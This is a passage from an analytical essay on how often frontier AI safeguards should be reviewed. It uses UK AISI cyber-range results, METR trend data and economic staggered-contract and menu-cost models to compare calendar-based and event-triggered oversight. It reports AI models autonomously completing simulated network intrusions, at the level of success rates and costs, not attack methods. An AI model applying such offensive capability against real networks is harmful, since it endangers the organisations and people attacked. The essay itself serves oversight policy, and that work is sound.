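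This is the best evidence for any of the three patterns, and it points to a rate change. But some of the acceleration could come from the way the index is built, because a rise from 140 to 150 need not represent the same gain in ability as a rise from 130 to 140. METR's time horizon uses a different scale, but it also relies largely on tasks that a computer can mark automatically. Developers train reasoning models on such tasks, so both measures may overstate how much progress sped up on other kinds of task.

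It is harder to say whether progress sped up again in 2026. In May, Todd reviewed the evidence in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and found a striking result on tasks AI agents carry out by themselves. But it was a single data point, and it might be a one-off step caused by an unusually large increase in training compute that developers couldn't repeat.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. That single score could be ordinary variation, a one-off step or the start of a change in the rate, and it will take scores from later models to tell which.

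METR concluded in November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, and Globaia notes that METR's estimate was higher than Anthropic's published one mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. Outsiders who had only the published figure would have underestimated the acceleration. METR also acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. The two companies' indexes differ, so the reports don't contradict each other, but a regulator would draw opposite conclusions from them about whether to shorten the review interval.

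### Britain's hacking tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has the most detailed record of how quickly AI is getting better at breaking into computers. It has two kinds of test. The first is a set of short, separate tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a single system. AISI uses these to calculate a time horizon much as METR does, but at 80 per cent reliability. The second is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model must break into and work through unaided.

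Growth on the short tasks sped up. In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

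Nobody knows how much better the models are, because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, and the longest would take a human expert only 12 hours. AISI had already limited how much text each model could process per task, because without the limit the models succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon. AISI said it couldn't tell whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or part of a new, faster one.

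Results on the ranges are similar. The Last Ones is a 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, in which the attacker has to steal data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, in three of ten attempts. A later version of the same model, which improved without a new release, finished in six of ten. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

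These were easy targets. Nobody was defending the networks, and the model started with network access and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had also planted a route for the attacker to find. AISI therefore began building harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency.

The hardest of these is Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. It follows many standard defensive practices and has no planted route in, so a model must find its own. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI expected it to stay difficult for some time.

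AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. An older OpenAI model never solved it.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to solve | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost to solve | – | $429 | $168 |

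A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. The fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models did original security research, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

The test conditions limit what can be concluded from these results. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally restrict help with hacking, so the results don't show what the public can do with these models. Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no security team to watch for and respond to intruders. It was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. The models had no internet access. A setup error also gave them more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no passwords. Thesis9's *Can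 GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models in effect started as attackers who already had a foothold, so the test measured their ability to move through a network more than their ability to get in from outside.

Some conditions put the models at a disadvantage, and AISI regards the result as a minimum. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, might also have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or better instructions, so the gap between it and GPT-6 Astra may be smaller than it appears.

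The NCSC thought this was a jump, and published its response under the title *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). But Zero Energy alone can't establish how large the rise was compared with the usual trend. AISI can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, and it has results from only three models, all from one company. The range is new, so there are no earlier results to compare them with.

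### Pass-or-fail scoring and the dispute over emergent abilities

Part of the contrast between no successes and complete success comes from how the test is scored. Researchers had argued over this problem a few years earlier. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper gave many examples, such as three-digit addition, in which models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. If abilities really appear like that, tests on current models give little warning of what larger ones will be able to do.

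Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued instead, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the sharp rises came mostly from the choice of score. If a sum is marked right only when every digit is right, a model that gets steadily better at single digits will fail nearly every sum for a long time and then quickly start to pass. When they gave partial credit for answers that were nearly right, the same models improved smoothly. In a large collection of language tests, more than 92 per cent of the apparently emergent abilities showed up under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. They also produced apparently emergent abilities in image models by choosing a harsh enough score.

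The same arithmetic applies to a long attack. If a model must complete n steps in a row and succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of finishing is pⁿ. For 32 steps:

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A model whose success rate on each step of a long attack rises from 90 to 99 per cent can go from almost always failing the whole attack to usually completing it. Multiplying the success rates of the steps only approximates real attacks, because a model can retry a failed step or get stuck on one that is much harder than the rest.

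AISI's own results on The Last Ones show the effect, because the range also records how far each model gets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how evaluators can score it by milestones as well as by pass or fail. No model had finished the range before Mythos Preview, which raised the rate of full completions from zero to three in ten. The average number of steps completed rose from 16, for Claude Opus 4.6, to 22. The step count shows a solid improvement over two months in something earlier models could already partly do.

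The security company Irregular provides a partial-credit comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In its FrontierCyber test, models try to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14 per cent with Sol to 63 per cent with Astra on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 on medium ones and from 17 to 39 on hard ones, while neither model solved any in the top category. On a test of complete attacks, the average rose from 27 to 59 per cent. Astra is clearly much better, but Sol was already partly capable, which Zero Energy's scoring could not show.

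Scoring doesn't explain every sharp rise. Du and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that on some tasks models improved suddenly once their general error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even under a smooth score.

The more important reply is that harm can be pass-or-fail too. An attacker who completes 31 of the 32 steps does not get the database. If the damage comes only at the end, the number of completed attacks is the right measure of danger, however smoothly the underlying skill grew. This doesn't hold for all harms, since an incomplete attack can still yield stolen passwords, and a human hacker can take over where the model got stuck. But the difference between a model that can complete an attack and one that nearly can matters a great deal to a regulator deciding whether safeguards are adequate.

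Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right about the same model. The smooth score is better for forecasting, while the all-or-nothing score often reflects the harm more closely. Anyone who followed the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones could see early in 2026 that models were halfway through and improving. They could have prepared for a model to finish, but could not have predicted the month it would happen.

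Two results far apart in time give little information about how performance changed between them, and the Remote Labor Index is an example. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as design work, at least as well as a human professional. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the measure in October 2025 and reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

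Steady growth could produce that increase, even though it looks like a huge leap. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose about 27-fold in about a year, which is nearly five doublings. If the odds had doubled steadily, a little faster than once every three months, the score would have gone from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent without a jump. The same announcement gives about 21 per cent for two other very recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high. That gap may point to a jump at the end of the year, but it may also reflect the high effort setting at which Anthropic ran Fable 5.2.

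### How many jumps there have been

No published result yet proves a one-off step in underlying ability, meaning a sudden rise followed by a return to the old rate of improvement. The best candidate was in spring 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 rose above a trend that AISI had already measured. Thesis9 reports that AISI has had to raise its forecasts repeatedly this year and sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing. A second change in the rate of improvement now fits better than a one-off step, though the evidence comes only from hacking.

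Zero Energy shows a step in what a model can finish. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and four months after Sol's release, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time. This result could reflect a step in the underlying skill or a fast trend that happened to reach the range's level of difficulty between July and November. The Remote Labor Index can't distinguish a step from a fast trend either. METR's and Epoch's longer series point to a fast trend that began when the rate of progress changed in 2024.

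If the 2024 acceleration, the spring results and Zero Energy each count as a jump, there have been three in under three years, or roughly one a year. If the two hacking results belong to a single acceleration, there have been two. Either count could easily be too low. Few fields have a government institute testing new models as closely as AISI tests them for hacking. And when a test reaches its ceiling, as METR's and AISI's both did in 2026, the next jump may not show up until somebody builds a harder test, which took five months in the case of Zero Energy.

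## Fixed-interval review modelled as a staggered contract

When reviews follow a calendar, the wait between a capability jump and the next review depends only on where in the interval the jump falls. Economists worked out the effects of this kind of timing in the late 1970s, mainly for wages. Some of their results are arithmetic and apply to AI reviews unchanged, but those that depend on how firms behave apply only by analogy.

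### Taylor's and Calvo's contracts

Most employers reset wages about once a year. The economist John Taylor built a model around this habit in papers of 1979 and 1980. Each contract fixes a wage for a known term, and contracts expire at different times, so only some wages can respond to news at any given date. In the simplest version, two equal groups take turns setting their wages for two periods. Taylor (2016) recalls in *The Staying Power of Staggered Wage and Price Setting Models in Macroeconomics* that earlier models let every wage change in every period and could not reproduce how slowly real economies recover from a shock.

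Real contracts vary in length. Taylor estimated that American ones ran from one to eight quarters, most commonly three. Guillermo Calvo saw these estimates and published a simplification in 1983, in which every price has the same chance of being reset in each period, however old it is.

The terms translate as follows:

| Staggered contracts | AI oversight |
|---|---|
| Price or wage | Safeguard |
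| Contract length | Review interval, T |
| Shock to costs or demand | Capability jump |
| Distance between the current price and the best price | Capability gap |
| Steady inflation | Steady growth in capability |

A yearly audit resembles a Taylor contract. Calvo's model describes reviews held at random, or whenever an agency happens to have staff free. Both are time-dependent rules.

Wage data fit Taylor's version better than Calvo's. Taylor describes a survey of 17,000 European firms in which about 60 per cent changed wages once a year and 55 per cent did so in a particular month. In French and American records, the chance of a wage change peaks sharply twelve months after the last one, whereas Calvo timing would produce no peak.

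### How long a jump waits

Suppose reviews take place every T months and a capability jump is equally likely at any moment. A jump that comes s months after one review is T − s months before the next, so the average delay is T/2 and the longest is T. With yearly reviews, the delay is six months on average and twelve at most.

Under Calvo timing with the same average frequency, the chance of a review in any short period is the length of that period divided by T. A developer that has already waited five months is no closer to a review than one that has just been reviewed. The average wait from any moment is therefore the full T, or twelve months if reviews come once a year on average, and there is no upper limit on how long a wait can last.

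The average wait doubles, although the number of reviews is the same, because a jump is more likely to fall in a long interval than in a short one. For any pattern of intervals:

average wait = average of the squared intervals ÷ (2 × average interval)

California's yearly framework review may refer to calendar years. If so, a developer could comply by holding reviews in January 2027, December 2028, January 2029 and December 2030, at intervals of 23 months, one month and 23 months. If that pattern continued, the average wait by the formula above would be (23² + 1²) ÷ 48, or about eleven months, and the developer would lose nearly all the benefit of a fixed schedule.

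Alvarez, Lippi and Passadore (2017), in *Are State- and Time-Dependent Models Really Different?*, find the same factor of two for a whole economy. When firms change prices equally often on average, a monetary shock has twice the total effect on output under Calvo's random timing as under Taylor's fixed intervals, because some firms adjust very late. Random reviews therefore mean a longer average wait than equally frequent fixed-interval reviews, which must be weighed against any benefit from keeping developers on their guard.

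They also find that, under any time-dependent rule, the size of a shock does not affect how fast prices respond. Likewise, the delay before a yearly review is the same for a jump of four doublings as for a jump of half a doubling, so the larger jump causes eight times the cumulative exposure. Under state-dependent rules, by contrast, a large enough shock makes every firm adjust at once.

### Common dates and staggered dates

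The share of developers reviewed since a jump also depends on whether they all hold their reviews on the same day. If the dates are evenly staggered, the share is t/T after t months and reaches one at month T, where T is the average number of months between a developer's reviews. With a common date, the share is zero until that date and one afterwards. Under Calvo timing, the unreviewed share shrinks by the same fraction every month, so the reviewed share is 1 − e^(−t/T). The table assumes one review a year on average and a common date seven months after the jump.

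| Months since the jump | Evenly staggered | Common date | Calvo timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 0% | 22% |
| 6 | 50% | 0% | 39% |
| 9 | 75% | 100% | 53% |
| 12 | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| 24 | 100% | 100% | 86% |

Staggered and common dates give the same average wait, T/2, but with a common date the outcome depends much more on when a change happens to fall. Olivei and Tenreyro (2010), in *Wage-setting patterns and monetary policy*, tested this by comparing the effects of unexpected changes in monetary policy at different times of year. Most Japanese firms set wages in the first half of the year, during a national wage round called the Shunto. Policy changes during the round had a fairly small effect on output, while those just after it had a remarkably large one. In the United States, where many firms decide on pay late in the year, policy changes in the first half had the larger effect.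 In Germany, France and Britain, where wage decisions are spread more evenly, the quarter in which policy changed mattered less.

Whether staggered or common review dates are better for AI depends on how harm arises. If twelve developers have yearly reviews, one each month, the first review after a jump in capability starts half a month later on average, and its findings can be used to warn the other eleven developers. But the last developer waits eleven and a half months on average. If attackers can do serious damage with any one poorly protected model, they can look for the developer whose review is furthest away. With a common date, every developer waits six months on average, so the warning arrives later but the last weak point is fixed sooner.

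Reviewers' limited capacity is a reason to stagger reviews. At METR's pace of one to two weeks per model, a team would need three to six months to test twelve models one after another. If all twelve reviews were due on the same date, the team would in practice either stagger them or rush them.

Current rules include both staggered and shared review dates. Under the European Code, the twelve months between framework assessments run from each developer's own release date, which staggers the assessments. California's rule would create a shared deadline of 31 December if "year" means a calendar year. Illinois's audit duty starts for every large developer in January 2028, so the first audits may happen close together.

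### How much capability grows between reviews

Even without jumps, steady growth in capability makes safeguards outdated. If capability doubles every d months, it rises by a factor of 2^(T/d) between reviews T months apart. With a doubling time of four months, close to recent estimates for task length, capability rises about 1.7-fold in a quarter, 2.8-fold in six months and eightfold in a year.

| Review interval | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3 months |
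|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 16 |

All three speeds have some support. The first two match the METR trends described earlier, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when METR revised its tasks and measured a slightly different set of models. That change alone raises the implied annual growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold, so a review interval based on these figures can only be approximate.

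The gap, measured in doublings, grows linearly from zero just after one review to T/d just before the next, where T is the review interval and d is the doubling time. With yearly reviews and a four-month doubling time, it reaches three doublings and averages one and a half. Cumulative exposure over the year is 1.5 × 12 = 18 doubling-months, excluding any jump or processing time.

### The best interval

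More frequent reviews leave smaller gaps but cost more. Alvarez and colleagues describe firms that face the same trade-off because they must pay for the information they need to set prices. If each check costs the same, the firms profit most by checking at fixed intervals. The following formula adapts this reasoning to AI, where capability mostly rises, whereas the firms' ideal prices move up and down at random.

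Let K be the full cost of one review, including staff time and delays. Capability grows by g doublings a month, and each doubling of gap costs society a per month. Spread over the interval, the review costs K/T a month. The gap averages gT/2, so it costs agT/2 a month, and the total is:

monthly cost = K/T + agT/2

Lengthening the interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where a small change in T makes no difference, which means that its derivative is zero:

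−K/T² + ag/2 = 0, so T* = √(2K/(ag))

Suppose, with invented figures, that a review costs $4.5 million, a gap of one doubling costs $1 million a month, and capability doubles every four months, so g is 0.25 doublings a month. The best interval is then √(9 ÷ 0.25) = 6 months.

Nobody knows the true value of a, but we can calculate the value that would make a given review interval the best choice. At a four-month doubling time, a yearly review is best only if the burden of one review equals the harm from 18 doubling-months of exposure. The equivalent is 4.5 doubling-months for a six-monthly review and about 1.1 for a quarterly one. A legislator who defends a yearly review at this pace has to believe that reviews are very burdensome, that a doubling of the gap does little harm, or that something other than the scheduled review will catch most of the danger.

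The cost of a review, K, depends partly on technique. METR estimates that the roughly 1,000 test runs for one model should take only about a day, but software failures, faulty tasks and manual checks for cheating stretch the work to weeks. If better tools cut K to a quarter, the best interval would halve. Anthropic, by contrast, lengthened its testing interval from three months to six in 2024 because it found that the shorter interval reduced quality too much.

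Because of the square root, the best interval changes proportionally less than the pace of AI. If capability grows twice as fast, the interval shortens only by a factor of about 1.4 (√2), from six months to 4.2 in the example. But the gap just before each review rises from 1.5 doublings to 2.1, so even reviewers who switch to the new best interval end up further behind. Keeping the six-month interval would raise the total cost by only 6 per cent compared with the new best interval.

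Anthropic's recent progress is a real example, since METR thinks its pace has about doubled. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) If a six-month review interval was right before, the best interval is now 4.2 months, with a range of 3.5 to 5.3. METR's estimate of the pace is hard to check because, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

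Wage-setters also seem to have adjusted only partly to faster inflation. Taylor cites research showing that American union contracts grew shorter as inflation rose but still averaged more than a year in the 1970s. Swedish contracts also never averaged less than a year. A square-root rule could explain this, but so could habit or the effort of bargaining.

The formula assumes that harm rises in proportion to the gap. If harm instead rises with the square of the gap, so that a gap of two doublings does four times as much harm as a gap of one, the same steps give T* = ∛(3K/(2ag²)), and doubling the pace shortens the interval by a factor of about 1.6. In the extreme case, where safeguards hold up to a certain gap and then fail completely, reviewers must halve the interval when the pace doubles.

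| How harm rises with the gap | Best interval before | Best interval after the pace doubles |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| With the square of the gap | 6 months | 3.8 months |
| Only beyond a fixed limit | 6 months | 3 months |

The lower rows are probably more realistic for pass-or-fail harms such as a completed hacking attack.

Jumps fit into the same formula. A jump of J doublings goes unreviewed for T/2 months on average, so v jumps a month add vJT/2 to the average gap, and g + vJ replaces g. In the example, one jump a year, of one doubling, would shorten the six-month interval to about 5.2 months. Sudden and gradual growth do the same harm per doubling as long as harm is proportional to the gap, but sudden growth is worse if harm rises with the square of the gap. A gap of two doublings for three months then causes 12 units of harm (2² × 3), while a gap of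 one doubling for six months causes 6, even though both amount to six doubling-months.

### Building in a margin for expected growth

A union that expects prices to rise 10 per cent over the year will ask for a starting wage above what is fair today, because that wage has to last all year. Taylor's *Aggregate Dynamics and Staggered Contracts* (1980) calls this "front-end loading", in which the whole adjustment for the contract comes in its first period.

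Reviewers can do the same by setting safeguards for the capability they expect later in the interval. If reviews are yearly and capability doubles every four months, a margin of one and a half doublings would be right on average, but safeguards would be too strict in the first half of the year and too weak in the second. A margin of three doublings would cover the whole year. A union and an employer may be content to be right on average, since each gains when the other loses. If weak safeguards are much more dangerous than strict ones, a reviewer should choose a margin closer to three doublings.

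A full margin also absorbs part of an unexpected jump. If capability jumps by one doubling, the margin runs out four months early, so capability exceeds the safeguards for the last four months before the review, or for less time if the jump comes within those months. The average wait between the jump and the review is still six months, but the safeguards are inadequate for an average of only about 3.3 of them.

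The drawback is that, on the day after the review, the safeguards suit models eight times as capable as the ones in use. Developers and customers lose legitimate uses for months, and companies will argue for a smaller margin. One compromise comes from long union contracts, which Taylor notes often schedule later raises in advance. A rule could likewise tighten safeguards every quarter between yearly reviews, without a new decision each time.

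How long a margin lasts depends on how fast capabilities improve, so reviewers need an accurate forecast to set it. If they expect a doubling every seven months and it happens every three, a margin meant to last a year runs out after a little over five months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Reviewers can base a forecast on the 12-month plans that developers must consider under the Code.

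Wage-setters also have an easier forecasting task, because they mostly need to predict one number, the rate of inflation, while AI reviewers need to predict which abilities will improve. Someone who correctly predicted the growth of task length in early 2026 could still have prepared for the wrong danger if they overlooked hacking.

### When developers follow one another

In Taylor's model, a shock affects wages for longer than any contract lasts. Workers and firms care about what others are paying, so those setting a wage look at wages fixed before the shock and adjust only partway. The next group then looks at these partly adjusted wages. Taylor called this the "contract multiplier". *Aggregate Dynamics and Staggered Contracts* gives an example with two-period contracts in which 63 per cent of a wage shock carries over from each round to the next, so about 16 per cent remains in contracts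 signed four periods after the shock.

AI developers have a similar reason to watch each other, because the one with the strictest safeguards may lose customers. Suppose two developers have yearly reviews six months apart, and capability suddenly doubles just before the first developer's review. If each does what the new capability requires, regardless of the other, the first closes its gap at once and the second after six months. Their average exposure is three doubling-months.

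Suppose each developer moves only halfway from its rival's current standard to the required one. The first covers half the jump, the second covers three quarters six months later, and the first reaches seven eighths after a year. Average exposure triples to nine doubling-months, even though both developers held every review on time. If each also considers the standard it expects its rival to set next, as wage-setters do in Taylor's model, exposure falls to 5.2 doubling-months. Developers could therefore shorten the lag by announcing planned safeguards early.

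Economists disagree about how strong the multiplier is for prices. Taylor cites a survey that found that the real effects of monetary shocks last three to five times longer than individual prices do. Critics, led by V. V. Chari, argued that a realistic multiplier is too small to explain such persistence. Defenders replied that the critics had assumed unrealistically short contracts. Erceg found a substantial multiplier in a model that combines wage and price contracts.

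There is only suggestive evidence that AI developers follow one another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind adopted similar testing triggers within about eight months, and all three later dropped them, but they may have been responding separately to the same problems. Regulators can shorten the lag in either case. In Taylor's model, shocks last longer when the central bank accommodates them. Similarly, a reviewer would prolong the lag by accepting "industry practice" as adequate, and would remove it by judging each developer against present capability.

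### Where the analogy breaks down

Firms in these models choose their own intervals, and they have good reason to choose well because they bear the loss from a bad price. An AI developer pays for much of its own review but bears only part of the harm from outdated safeguards. If it bears a share s of that harm, it prefers an interval of T*/√s. A developer that bears a quarter of the harm would want to wait twice as long as is best for society, and one that bears a hundredth would want to wait ten times as long. This is a reason for an outside body to impose the review date, although a regulator that ignores the developer's costs may demand reviews too often.

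Resetting a price also closes the gap at once, whereas an AI review may take months or reveal a danger for which nobody has a good safeguard. With reviews every T months and a processing time of L months, the average governance lag is T/2 + L months. If L is two months, moving from yearly to six-monthly reviews cuts the average lag from eight months to five, and no schedule can bring it below two.

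The average wait of T/2 also requires that jumps come at random relative to the review dates. But developers decide when to release their models, and if they tend to do so just after a scheduled review, the average wait is close to T.

Fixed schedules are also less rigid in practice than in the models. Taylor describes research on Iceland, where half of all wage changes took place in January, a clear sign that employers set wages by the calendar. Later work that focused more on the global financial crisis found more evidence that employers responded to conditions. AI officials and developers can also depart from a schedule, as the EU did when it amended the AI Act early. The waits calculated here therefore assume that everyone keeps to the calendar. A jump large enough to alarm people may lead to an earlier review even if no rule requires one.

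## Event-triggered review modelled as state-dependent pricing

Event-triggered review is the counterpart of what economists call state-dependent pricing. If progress is perfectly steady, a trigger is no better than a well-chosen schedule. It is much better when progress is irregular, and most useful after a large jump, but only if somebody can see how far capability has moved.

### Menu costs and the inaction band

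A restaurant that raises its prices has to print new menus. Economists call any fixed cost of changing a price a menu cost, including the staff time spent choosing the new price. Because a small change costs as much as a large one, the restaurant does best to ignore small errors for a while. Small errors also do little harm, because near the best price the lost profit rises roughly with the square of the error. A price that is 2 per cent wrong loses about a quarter as much profit as one that is 4 per cent wrong. The range of errors a firm tolerates is its inaction band, and when the error reaches the edge, the firm pays the menu cost and resets the price.

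AI reviews have fixed costs too, because much of the work is the same whether capability has risen a little or a lot. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that a formal audit often takes several weeks of preparation, fieldwork and reporting. Staff have to give interviews, find documents and track fixes, which takes them away from safety and engineering work.

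Caballero and Engel trace the theory to papers of 1977 and 1983 by Eytan Sheshinski and Yoram Weiss, which dealt with firms whose costs only rise. Inflation slowly erodes such a firm's price relative to everyone else's. The firm lets this relative price fall to a lower limit, s, and then raises it to an upper limit, S.

Caplin and Spulber (1987), in *Menu Costs and the Neutrality of Money*, found that when many firms follow such a rule, the average price need not adjust slowly even if each firm does. Suppose the band is 10 per cent wide, firms are spread evenly across it, and costs rise by 1 per cent. A tenth of the firms reach the lower limit, and each raises its price by 10 per cent. The average price therefore rises by 1 per cent, as it would if every firm had raised its price by 1 per cent.

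This works because the firms that change their prices are the ones "whose prices are most out of line", as Mikhail Golosov and Robert Lucas wrote in *Menu Costs and Phillips Curves* (2007), rather than a random sample. Golosov and Lucas called this the selection effect. They thought Caplin and Spulber's example too unrealistic to fit to data, so they built a model in which each firm also faces shocks of its own.

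The main attraction of triggers for AI is selection, meaning that they send reviewers to the largest gap first. Under a calendar, reviewers may spend March on a developer whose models have barely changed, while a competitor whose models have improved fourfold waits until November.

### Why steady growth gives triggers no advantage

Suppose capability grows by g doublings a month and a review is due whenever the gap reaches B doublings. The gap takes B/g months to get there, every time. If capability doubles every four months, a trigger set at one and a half doublings fires every six months. A six-month calendar would give exactly the same dates, at the same cost and with the same exposure. The best width for the band follows from the best interval calculated earlier:

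B* = gT* = √(2Kg/a)

With the invented figures used there, the best band is 1.5 doublings. If progress is steady, reviews can be scheduled in advance, just as a firm facing constant inflation could schedule its next ten price changes. Any advantage of a trigger over a calendar must therefore come from progress that the people who set the calendar did not foresee.

One kind of surprise is a lasting change of pace. Suppose capability starts to double every two months instead of every four. The trigger then fires every three months without anyone amending the rule, while scheduled reviews stay six months apart. But three months may be too short, because reviews cost money. If harm is proportional to the gap, the ideal interval is 4.2 months, and both rules miss it by the same factor. The trigger is clearly better only if harm rises faster than the gap does.

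| How harm rises with the gap | Six-month calendar: cost above the minimum | Trigger at 1.5 doublings: cost above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 6% | 6% |
| With the square of the gap | 26% | 5% |
| Only beyond a limit of 1.5 doublings | Safeguards fail half the time | None |

Even in the first row, the two mistakes harm different people. Too many reviews waste developers' and reviewers' time, while too few leave the public exposed.

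### What triggers gain when progress is irregular

Control engineers have calculated how much a trigger improves control of a system that moves by chance. They usually measure a system at fixed intervals and correct it each time, but can also wait to correct it until it has moved a set distance. Bernhardsson and Åström (1999), in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, compared the two methods on a driftless random walk, a quantity that moves up and down by chance with no trend.

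The difference between capability and its forecast behaves more like this than capability itself, which mostly rises. If safeguards are scheduled in advance to tighten at the expected pace, like raises in long union contracts, the remaining error can go either way, and safeguards may turn out too weak or needlessly strict.

We can choose units so that the expected squared error grows by one each month after a correction. If corrections happen every T months, the expected squared error rises steadily from 0 to T between corrections, so its average is T/2.

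With a trigger, the correction comes when the error reaches d in either direction. The expected squared error still grows by one a month, so it takes d² months on average to reach d². Setting d² = T therefore gives the same number of corrections as the calendar. Over time, the errors form a triangular pattern, with most of them near zero and none at the edges. The density at an error of x is (d − |x|)/d², and the mean squared error is:

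2 ∫₀ᵈ x² (d − x)/d² dx = d²/6 = T/6

The trigger thus cuts the mean squared error to a third with the same number of corrections. At an average of one correction a year, the error is 6 with the calendar and 2 with the trigger. The calendar would need a correction every four months to match the trigger.

Bernhardsson and Åström also give a larger figure, 4.7, for the trigger's advantage over conventional periodic control. Conventional control spreads each correction over the following interval and has a mean squared error of (3 + √3)T/6, or about 0.79T. The threefold figure is the fairer measure of timing alone because it assumes an immediate correction under both rules.

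Checking periodically instead of continuously reduces the gain but does not eliminate it. By the engineers' approximation, checking the error once a month, and correcting it only if it is beyond d, gives a mean squared error of 2.8 instead of 2. A quarterly check gives 4, still below 6. The gain is larger in an unstable system, where errors tend to grow by themselves. If better models speed up the research behind their successors, errors in a capability forecast may grow this way too.

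### The kurtosis formula

Economists reached the same fractions by a different method. Alvarez and colleagues studied a small, unexpected increase in the money supply, which raises output until prices catch up, and added up the extra output over time. The counterpart here is the cumulative exposure that follows a small capability jump. They showed that when inflation is low, the only features of price changes that affect the total are their frequency and the kurtosis of their sizes. It makes no difference whether a calendar or a menu cost produced the changes.

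Kurtosis is high when a few changes are far larger than the rest. It is the average fourth power of the changes, divided by the square of their average square. Leaving out a constant for how strongly output responds to prices, the formula is:

cumulative effect ≈ size of shock × kurtosis ÷ (6 × frequency)

If prices change once every T months on average, the frequency is 1/T, and the effect per unit of shock is kurtosis × T/6.

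| Rule | Sizes of the changes | Kurtosis | Effect per unit of shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple menu cost | All equal to d, up or down | 1 | T/6 |
| Taylor's fixed intervals | A bell curve | 3 | T/2 |
| Calvo's random timing | Many small, a few very large | 6 | T |

The results for Taylor and Calvo match the average waits calculated earlier for fixed and random dates. A direct calculation confirms the menu-cost result. A price with error x accumulates an expected total error of (d²x − x³)/3 before its next reset. A small shock to every x changes that total by d²/3 − x² per unit of shock. The average of x² is d²/6, as in the engineers' problem, so the average effect is d²/3 − d²/6 = d²/6, or T/6.

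It is no coincidence that the engineers' T/2 and T/6 appear again. In their random walk, the expected fourth power of the error grows each month by six times its expected square. Over a whole interval, the fourth power therefore builds up to an average of 6 × T × mean squared error. The average squared change is T, so dividing by T² gives the kurtosis, and rearranging gives:

mean squared error = kurtosis × T/6

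If each developer is reviewed once a year on average, a capability jump of a tenth of a doubling causes 1.2 doubling-months of exposure with reviews at random times, 0.6 with reviews on fixed dates and 0.2 with a simple trigger. These figures exclude processing time.

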